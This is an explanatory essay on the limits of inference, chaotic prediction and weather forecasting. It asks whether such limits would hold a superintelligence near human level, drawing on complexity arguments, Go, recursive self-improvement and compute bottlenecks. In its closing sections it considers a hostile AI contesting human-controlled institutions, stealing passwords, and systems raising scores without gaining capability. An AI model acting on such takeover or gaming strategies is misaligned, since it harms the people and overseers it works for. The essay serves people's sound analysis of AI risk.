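If the data are 2^k times as probable under one hypothesis as under another, they provide k bits of evidence for it and multiply its odds against the other by 2^k. Ten heads in a row are 1,024 times as probable with a double-headed coin as with a fair one, so they provide ten bits of evidence that the coin is double-headed. If the data are equally probable under both hypotheses, even a terabyte provides no evidence for one over the other.

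### Why computation adds no evidence

According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no computation can add information about the world to the data it starts from. Let X be a fact about the world, Y some data about it, and Z the result of any computation on Y. Then

I(Z;X) ≤ I(Y;X)

where I(Y;X) is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X.

A photograph of a number plate may be so blurred that the last digit could equally well be a 3 or an 8. A program that sharpens the photograph would produce the same picture whichever digit was on the plate, so if it drew a crisp 8, it would be wrong half of the time.

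The theorem applies when Y is the computation's only source of information about X. A list of registered plates might settle the question, but it would be additional data. The theorem also does not determine how much of the available evidence anyone has extracted. A page of text encrypted with AES usually contains enough evidence to identify the key, though nobody can do the computation needed to find it. A better reasoner can therefore find evidence that people have missed, up to the limit set by the data.

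### Three frames of a falling apple

People disagree about how far above human performance that limit is. In *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story, Yudkowsky imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second. After a month and a half, people have received about four million bits, which encode a single picture of a universe with different physics. Another picture arrives every ten years. People work out most of the other universe's physics from the first three, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

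Yudkowsky concludes that humans come nowhere near using data efficiently. He argues that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps ranking it behind Newton's theory.

1. The laws of physics are fairly simple, and Bernhard Riemann had invented the geometry that general relativity uses before Einstein needed it.
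2. A powerful mind could therefore think of such laws from mathematics alone, before it saw any data.
3. Each bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, but a few frames contain a great many bits. Yudkowsky gives no figures, but an uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels has 7.4 million bits, while a law that takes 1,000 characters to write down has about 8,000.
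4. People who hear that inference has a limit tend to assume that the limit is near human performance, and nothing supports that assumption.

The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 by examining what each frame could reveal. The physicist reads the passage as claiming that the frames would make the theory reasonably likely, which is more than Yudkowsky wrote.

1. The first frame rules out a vast number of possible worlds. If the apple has turned slightly by the second, the changes in its pattern could reveal a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame could reveal acceleration.
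2. After that, the returns fall quickly. Frame 21 shows little that the first 20 did not.
3. The acceleration has many possible causes. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might simply accelerate unless something stops them.
4. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10^25 times as massive as anything in the picture. The simpler explanations don't.
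5. Even a mind that had settled on Newton's theory would have no reason to replace it. The classic evidence for general relativity is a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree a century and a tiny bending of starlight near the Sun.

Filming two apples would not help. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons, which would move each about a nanometre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times as hard. The effects of relativity are smaller still. *The Apple Falls the Slowest from the Tree* explains that, in general relativity, an apple near the Earth falls because time runs more slowly lower down. The rate of time differs by only about one part in 10^16 over one metre of height, which is far too little to show up in a video.

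titotal illustrated the reply with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics. The software behind them contained neither theory of gravity, so a mind that inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

The two positions are closer than they look, because a mind can think of a theory without having evidence for it. The two theories predict the same video, so watching it doesn't change their relative odds. If a mind halved a theory's weight for every extra bit in its description, as in Solomonoff induction, a theory 100 bits longer than its rival would start at odds of about 10^30 to 1 against.

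The accelerating spaceship that titotal offers as a rival explanation favours Yudkowsky in one respect, because it is close to Einstein's own starting point, that someone in a closed cabin can't tell gravity from acceleration. A video of objects that all fall at the same rate might suggest that idea. But Einstein also relied on what physicists had learned about light and electromagnetism, little of which a webcam would show. A superintelligence might well invent general relativity while watching an apple, but it couldn't know that the theory was true.

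### Prior knowledge and experiments

Real AI systems start with far more than three frames, as titotal accepts. A system that has read a physics textbook has the results of centuries of experiments. Prior knowledge reduces the evidence a new case requires. Picking one of a million equally likely explanations takes about 20 bits of evidence, but if earlier work has reduced the list to 16, four bits are enough. The data-processing inequality still holds, because the prior knowledge came from other observations.

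Experiments help because the observer can choose which data to collect. Suppose a cable has 1,024 segments and one of them is broken. A test at any joint shows which side the break is on. An engineer who always tests the middle of the remaining stretch needs ten tests. Someone who receives the results of tests at random joints needs about 1,500 on average, because the joints at both ends of the broken segment have to come up by chance.

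An experiment can also isolate an effect that is hard to detect in ordinary observations. In the 1790s Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between lead balls, the largest of which weighed about 160 kilograms. He hung a rod from a thin wire so that a tiny force would turn it, and enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. titotal argues that nobody could have collected such data by accident. An AI system might deduce the laws of physics from the same experiments much faster than people did, but someone would still have to carry them out.

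Estimates of how much data a task needs can also be badly wrong. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take 10^30 years of data. AI models now do it with about 40 years of data, and outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and copy what happened next. Neural networks instead learn general rules, and can apply what they learn in one region to another. The old estimate therefore applied only to one method, unlike the limit of one hypothesis in 2^n, which applies to every method.

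### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A system is chaotic if small differences between its possible starting states grow exponentially, even though exact rules determine everything it does. A simple example is to take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole part and repeat. Starting from 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Starting from 0.301 gives almost the same sequence: 0.602, 0.204, 0.408 and 0.816. But after eight steps, the sequences have reached 0.8 and 0.056.

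In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point. Someone who knows the first ten digits of the starting number can therefore forecast about ten steps, and each further step requires one more digit.

The same reasoning gives a general formula for the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead a system can be forecast before small errors in the starting data swamp the forecast. If the initial error is δ and errors grow at a rate λ, the error after time t is δe^(λt). The forecast fails when this reaches the largest tolerable error, Δ. Solving for t gives

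t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

and errors double every (ln 2)/λ. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates λ for a range of AI weather models at 0.3 to 0.5 per day, a doubling time of roughly two days. The table shows how much forecast time better starting data would buy at that rate.

| Improvement in the starting data | Extra forecast time |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 days |
| 10 times | 6.6 days |
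| 1,000 times | 20 days |
| 1 million times | 40 days |
| 1 billion times | 60 days |

Data a thousand times better would extend a forecast by only about 20 days. More computing power can't replace better data. As the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) put it, if observations can't show which of several starting states is the true one, nobody has a basis for saying which of the later states will follow.

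How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted depends heavily on the system. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to grow large.

Quantum mechanics ensures that the initial error is never zero. In the standard theory, nothing in the present determines when a particular radioactive atom will decay. If its half-life is an hour, no mind can do better than give it a 50 percent chance of surviving the hour. Some interpretations of the theory add hidden facts that determine when the atom will decay, but no one can use those facts to make a better prediction. Chaos can amplify this randomness. Even if the initial error were only 10^-20 of the tolerable one, it would ruin the forecast in 133 days if it doubled every two days.

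### A fixed horizon for the weather

In 1969 Lorenz argued that weather forecasts have a limit that better data cannot remove, whereas the formula allows any horizon with good enough data. He wrote in his abstract that the time before two nearly identical states become completely different "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". *The real butterfly effect*, a 2014 review, argues that Lorenz meant this limit by the butterfly effect, a phrase now commonly used for ordinary chaos.

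The claim depends on how the atmosphere's motions interact. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, Lorenz proposed that a flow has a finite prediction horizon if errors spread from small scales to larger ones and double faster at smaller scales. In the atmosphere, errors in the position and strength of a storm system double in about three days, errors in a single cloud double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the cloud double faster still.

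Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates the consequence with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes 10 kilometres wide and can forecast storm systems seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes removes some error, but the errors that remain are smaller in scale and grow twice as fast, so the improvement buys only 3.5 more days. Halving the width again buys 1.75 days. The total is

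7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + ... = 14 days

After 23 halvings, the boxes would be about a millimetre wide and the horizon would be less than a tenth of a second short of 14 days. The factor of two is only an illustration, but the total is finite whenever each halving adds a fixed fraction of the time the previous one added.

As of 2024, nobody had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, behave this way. Palmer linked the question to the prize problem of whether those equations always have smooth solutions. The blog Computational Complexity reports that OpenAI solved that problem in September 2026, but a solution does not by itself show how many days ahead anyone can forecast the weather.

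Other scientists doubt that the smallest scales matter as much. A letter in Physics Today replied to Palmer that a butterfly can't cause a tornado, because friction between air molecules damps out disturbances as small as the flap of its wings. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors at large scales may have limited forecasts of two winter storms, which suggests that small errors in the large-scale data can harm a forecast as much as missing the small scales altogether.

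The usual estimate of a two-week limit on weather prediction is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Later simulations gave similar or somewhat longer limits, including 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

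The clearest recent support comes from Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). They ran a physics-based weather model from slightly different starting states and reduced the differences step by step, from the size of today's errors to a thousandth of that. At first the forecast horizon lengthened steadily, as the simple formula predicts. Below about a tenth of today's errors, each further reduction lengthened it less, and it levelled off at 12 or 13 days. The figure depends on how much error one tolerates, and it describes a model rather than the atmosphere.

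### Tests with AI weather models

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they compared each forecast with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted the starting data to reduce the error. The adjusted data cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 percent. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill for 33 days.

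Vonich and Hakim chose the starting data using the later weather, so these were not predictions. Each set contains about 10.8 million adjustable numbers, which can encode a lot of information about that weather. The experiment shows that some starting data lead GraphCast to a good 30-day forecast, but not that anyone could find those data in time to make a real prediction.

Vonich and Hakim drew a stronger conclusion, that the large-scale weather is probably predictable for at least this long. The average adjustment gives this some support, because it strengthened the tropical circulation, which weather-balloon measurements suggest the original data underestimate. But most of the benefit disappeared in a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. At four days, the adjusted data reduced GraphCast's error by 62 percent and Pangu-Weather's by only 21 percent, so many of the adjustments were probably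 compensating for GraphCast's flaws.

In their next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. Changing as few as 90,112 numbers in the model reduced the error at ten days by about as much as changing the starting data had. A good fit therefore isn't enough to tell whether the starting data or the model was at fault. Vonich and Hakim say this makes their earlier reading of the 30-day result uncertain, because they don't know where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins.

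AI models are also a poor test of Lorenz's claim because they don't reproduce the mechanism behind it. Selz and Craig gave six of them starting states that differed by a thousandth of today's errors. In some models, the differences grew slowly, as though better data could extend a forecast without limit. In others, they grew fast at first, but only because of numerical noise such as rounding errors. For two models, this noise vanished on a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) studied four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales in all four, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly.

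Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested this with a simplified atmosphere of eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. A neural network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them about seven times as accurately as one trained on all the variables at short intervals. Only the second network's errors grew rapidly, as they do in the real equations. The first had learned the average effect of the fast variables without picking up their errors.

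This helps to explain why AI forecasts are so good, but it doesn't make the real atmosphere predictable any further ahead, because the small motions still occur there. The new experiments cast doubt on the two-week figure, which is an estimate from models, but they haven't replaced it.

How far ahead a forecast can reach also depends on what is being predicted. ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, reported in 2015 that it could skilfully predict monthly average sea temperatures linked to El Niño, and average storm activity across a whole ocean basin, months ahead. Such averages change slowly and don't depend on where each storm is on a given day.

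### Steering and preparing

Controlling a system can take much less information than predicting it. Nobody can predict where a broom balanced on its handle will fall, but a person can keep it upright by watching it and moving a hand.

Frequent correction works because it gives errors little time to grow. If errors double every two days, an initial error of 1 percent exceeds a tolerance of 10 percent after about 6.6 days without correction. If a controller brings the error back to 1 percent every day, it never exceeds about 1.4 percent. According to control theory, the controller in the simplest case needs only a little more than one bit of new measurement per doubling time for as long as the control lasts, whereas a forecaster would need all of those bits at the start.

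Chaos can reduce the force needed to steer a system, because small pushes have large effects. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how tiny, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system on a regular path. But the controller has to measure the system and act on it fast enough, and nobody can yet do this with the weather.

People who can't steer a system can still prepare for several outcomes. Weather centres typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If the results stay close together, the weather is unusually predictable, and if they spread out, their proportions give rough probabilities. Palmer describes how aid agencies now use these probabilities to decide when to send food, medicine and shelter before a disaster. If sending supplies early costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of storm damage, it is worth doing whenever the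 chance of the storm is above 10 percent, so the agency should send them at 30 percent even though the storm will probably miss.

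## Whether the limits would hold a superintelligence near human level

Some critics of AI risk infer from limits like these that a superintelligence could never be much more powerful than people. Their argument has four steps.

1. Most valuable tasks are computationally hard, or depend on systems that nobody can forecast far ahead.
2. On such tasks, each further gain takes steeply more computation, data or time than the last.
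3. Extra intelligence therefore soon yields little.
4. So a superintelligence would not be much more powerful than people.

### Who makes the argument

Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, makes a version of this argument in a passage that Gwern quotes. He notes that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, and he describes intelligence as "a huge constellation of tasks of widely differing complexity". He expects machines to take over more and more jobs but to leave plenty of work that they cannot do. Adams likewise wants to judge what AI can do by how hard the problems are, because "intelligence" has no technical definition.

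The futurist Ramez Naam applied the argument to machines that design better machines. Chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows steeply with their size. If designing a mind is a similar problem, each improvement will take more work than the last. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, also argues that good ideas become harder to find. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of chip density eventually took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

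Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes, an effect he called the "complexity brake". Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* applies Allen's idea to current AI systems and predicts that adding computing power and AI agents to a problem will produce more and more wasted and repeated work.

### Hard in theory, manageable in practice

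Naam cited protein folding, or working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, as one example of an exponentially difficult problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts most protein shapes well enough that two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The hardness result still holds for arbitrary chains, but natural proteins evolved to fold reliably, and AlphaFold learned from the many shapes biologists had already measured.

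Gwern's essay lists other ways to avoid the worst case. A planner can accept an approximate answer or change the task to suit the machine. A driverless car can use laser sensors that would only distract a human driver, and a warehouse robot doesn't need good vision if the floor has barcodes.

Complexity theory has some practical bearing on the limits of AI and people. Nobody can break a well-made cipher by brute force, and random 3-SAT formulas with a few hundred variables can be too hard for the best solvers. *10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far when it concludes that the theory has no such bearing. A hardness theorem is a good reason to expect difficulty if there is also evidence that typical cases are hard. No one has such evidence for most valuable tasks, such as designing a drug or running a company.

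### What Go shows about perfect play

The board game Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, far more than a computer the size of the observable universe could have checked by now. Deciding which side can force a win on an n-by-n board is NP-hard. Perfect play is therefore probably out of reach for any machine.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo nevertheless beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. It used neural networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who was ahead, so it had to search only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. By 2018, according to Gwern, a human working with a Go program played no better than the program alone. Myhrvold had mentioned that machines already played chess and Go at a superhuman level, which undermines his inference that humans are safe because problems are hard.

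A player wins at Go by playing better than the opponent, and human play was far enough from perfect that much better play was possible. In a remark that Gwern quotes, Aaronson makes the same point about conflict between humans and machines. To defeat humanity, he says, robots would only need better rules of thumb than evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

Go also shows that superhuman play can have gaps. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. Go has exact rules, visible pieces and unlimited practice games, which most human affairs lack. Its example shows that machines can outperform humans at a hard task, but not by how much they could do so in medicine or war.

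### How small edges add up

Even if extra intelligence brings only a small gain on each task, the total effect may be large. Gwern points out that the argument from limits must also assume that small gains bring small rewards and that those rewards do not accumulate.

Neither assumption holds in contests. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, and the world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882. The standard formula turns that difference of 476 points into an expected score of

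1/(1 + 10^(−476/400)) = 0.94

If draws are ignored, Komodo would win 94 percent of single games and 99.8 percent of five-game matches. The comparison is rough, because programs and people are rated against different opponents. Much smaller edges can also be decisive over many games. A player who wins 55 percent of games will win the majority of 1,001 games more than 99.9 percent of the time.

A shipping company that cut its costs by 1 or 2 percent would have a major advantage, because profit margins in the industry are only a few percent. Gwern also notes that a human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. Each additional neuron probably brought less benefit than the one before, but together they were enough for humans to remake the planet.

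Software also has the advantage of being easy to copy, which doesn't depend on solving harder problems. Training one human Go champion takes more than 15 years, while anyone with the hardware can copy a champion program in minutes. A million copies of a system no smarter than a good engineer would be a powerful workforce.

Naam's calculation about self-improvement also allows a large gain. He reasoned that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design one only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. The figure is √2/2, because doubling the effort raises the achievable intelligence by a factor of only √2. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself, which would give 100 percent.

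A later version of Naam's model starts with a mind of intelligence 1 that can create one of intelligence 2. If the difficulty of creating a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and each generation has the same time and hardware, successive generations reach 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and approach 4. Growth therefore levels off at four times the intelligence of the original designers, though more hardware would raise that limit. Diminishing returns can thus limit growth to a level that is still far above human intelligence.

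### What extra intelligence cannot replace

The argument from limits is much stronger for some goals than for others. Some goals need an exact answer, such as finding a cryptographic key. A thief who knows 250 of a key's 256 bits can try the 64 remaining possibilities, but a guess that is close to the key by some other measure may be useless. Chaos puts other goals out of reach, such as forecasting a particular day's weather a year ahead. A machine that doesn't have these goals can often avoid such tasks, for instance by stealing a password instead of breaking a key, or by preparing for several kinds of weather instead of forecasting it.

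Experiments also take time. If developing a drug takes ten years, eight of them spent on laboratory work and clinical trials, a machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need eight years. But it might choose its experiments better. Roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail, so a machine that picked drugs with a 50 percent chance of success would get five times as many treatments from the same number of trials.

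Rivals and institutions would also react to a hostile AI. A chess program starts with the same pieces as its opponent, whereas a hostile AI would start in a world where people control the factories, power stations and armies. Governments can change laws, and companies can replace a weak code before anyone attacks it, as they began to do in December 2026. Rival AI systems might cancel much of one machine's advantage. These reactions protect people only if people notice the danger in time and the rival systems are on their side. They are a reason to expect a contest, but the argument from limits needs the stronger claim that the machine would have no great advantage in one.

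### Amodei's returns to intelligence

Amodei takes a middle position, using the economic concept of marginal returns, the benefit of adding one more unit of something. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so if it has run out of planes, the marginal return to hiring another pilot is low. Amodei proposes asking similarly how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He lists five factors that can limit how much intelligence helps.

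| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones |
| Need for data | Biologists have few measurements that isolate one effect from thousands of others |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict far ahead how three bodies will orbit one another |
| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits |
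| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

Amodei expects most of these constraints to loosen with time. Better experimental methods might let researchers learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, and governments might simplify clinical trials.

Biology is his main example. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His evidence is that many came late. CRISPR, a method of editing genes, uses a bacterial immune mechanism that biologists have known about since the 1980s. They took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes, apparently because they lacked the idea rather than an experiment.

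The tenfold figure is a guess, and hindsight makes missed ideas look more obvious than they were. But Amodei's framework is more useful than a general claim of diminishing returns, because it allows the return to intelligence to differ by task. In mathematics, where proofs don't require experiments, that return has turned out to be very high.

### Diminishing returns in AI research

AI research matters most here, because better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. If this worked through better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips, AI might get far beyond human level before anyone had built many more factories or power stations.

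Whether the feedback speeds up or dies away depends on a number researchers call r, which is how many times AI software's efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research and its output rises in proportion to its efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
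|---|---|
| 2 | 71% |
| 1.5 | 79% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 126% |
| 0.5 | 200% |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows, but continues, if r is below 1. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives one reason r might be low. Some improved algorithms work well only in models trained with more computing power and data. If holding training computation constant would halve the rate of progress, it would also halve the estimate of r. An estimate of 1.5 would become 0.75, which is low enough to prevent an explosion.

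Forethought considers scarce data a weaker obstacle. Today's systems learn from a vast amount of human writing about existing methods, but no comparable body of writing will exist for methods that AI invents. AI systems will also have to create training data better than any human could supply. Both problems would slow each step, perhaps by 50 percent. But if they slow every step by the same proportion, they don't change whether each step is faster than the last.

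The evidence on progress is mixed. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last.

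METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports the other side. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

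The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public.

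METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train models as the cause, but Anthropic may also have used more computation for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computation for experiments)^0.45

With computation fixed, ten times as much labour would speed up progress only 3.5-fold, and a hundred times as much about 13-fold. A company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would therefore want to buy them more computation. Allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. These figures depend on assumed exponents, but the model shows how a shortage of chips could limit a large population of AI researchers.

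The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to change AI research as it has changed mathematics. In both fields, a system can try many ideas, combine results from different areas and check what works, and AI companies mainly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. His *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* addresses the objection that choosing what to measure is most of the problem, since a system can raise its score without becoming more capable. Patel replies that good tests exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. That answers part of the objection, but testing general ability can take far longer than checking a proof.

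In November 2026 Patel hosted a debate between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Patel says they disagree mainly about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. Erdil doubts that better algorithms alone, with fixed chips and little new data from outside, would keep the explosion going through many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to automate their research fully, most likely in 2027, and thinks weaknesses such as slow learning from data would then disappear fairly quickly.

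Erdil, the more sceptical participant, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. His scepticism is therefore about how fast AI will improve, and neither participant argues that progress will stop near human level. Both also think the situation is serious enough that society needs a plan.

### What physics permits and what people can build

A superintelligence may take a long time to acquire a capability that physics permits. The laws of physics would allow a kilogram of ordinary matter to perform 10^40 operations a second, but even with a correct design, building such a machine would require materials, tools and tests.

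In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Ho (2026) urges people to think harder about what it would take to build a Dyson sphere, a vast array of collectors that captures a star's whole output. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26. Energy use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's output, which would take about 1,500 years at 2 percent annual growth, or 44 years if self-replicating machines doubled it every year. Physics allows either pace, so the forecast depends on how quickly such machines could mine, manufacture and repair.

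Each generation of self-improvement also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the time needed for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. If training and testing a new system takes at least three months, there can be at most four generations a year. If capability doubled with each generation, systems would still be 16 times as capable after a year.

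Extrapolating a formula too far can also make what is physically possible look like a forecast. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses an estimate of how much more efficient than a human brain AI could become, based on a formula for training language models. In this estimate, the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts the estimate.

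### Which limits bind first

The limits that bind now are mostly practical, and the fundamental physical ones are far away.

| Limit | When it binds | What could ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and electric power | Now | More factories and power stations, more efficient chips |
| Experiments that take a fixed time | Now, especially in medicine | Parallel experiments, better methods, better choice of what to test |
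| Scarce data | Now, where measurements are few or costly | New instruments, algorithms that need fewer examples |
| Forecasts of daily weather | Within about two weeks, by the usual estimate | Better starting data, up to a point |
| Efficiency of conventional chips | After about a 200-fold gain on the H100 | New kinds of hardware |
| Landauer limit | After about a 240-million-fold gain on the H100 | Reversible computing |
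| Speed of ordinary matter | About 10^23 times above a generous estimate for the brain | Denser or more exotic matter, if anyone could control it |

Chips and power limit the number of machines more than the intelligence of each one. A one-gigawatt power station could supply about 1.4 million H100 chips, ignoring cooling and other equipment. If Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation is right, each chip could do roughly as much as one brain, given good enough software. The electricity supply is therefore already large enough to run many fast machines.

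Competition for chips is already intense. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a 2026 interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, the speakers expect those two companies to outbid others for most of the usable supply within a few years. They also expect total spending on AI infrastructure to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade, and discuss whether this much borrowing could cause a debt crisis. A shortage of money could therefore come before a shortage of electricity.

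The need for experiments and data slows some kinds of work more than others. It hardly slows a machine that is proving theorems or looking for flaws in software, two skills that matter for security, but it could hold back work on a cancer treatment for years. A machine could therefore become dangerous in some fields long before it became useful in others.

Governments can regulate chips and power stations, but not physical limits such as the speed of light. Tadepalli argues that if AI experiments need a lot of computation, rules restricting it would effectively slow AI research. Those rules would be less effective if better algorithms reduced the computation each experiment needs.
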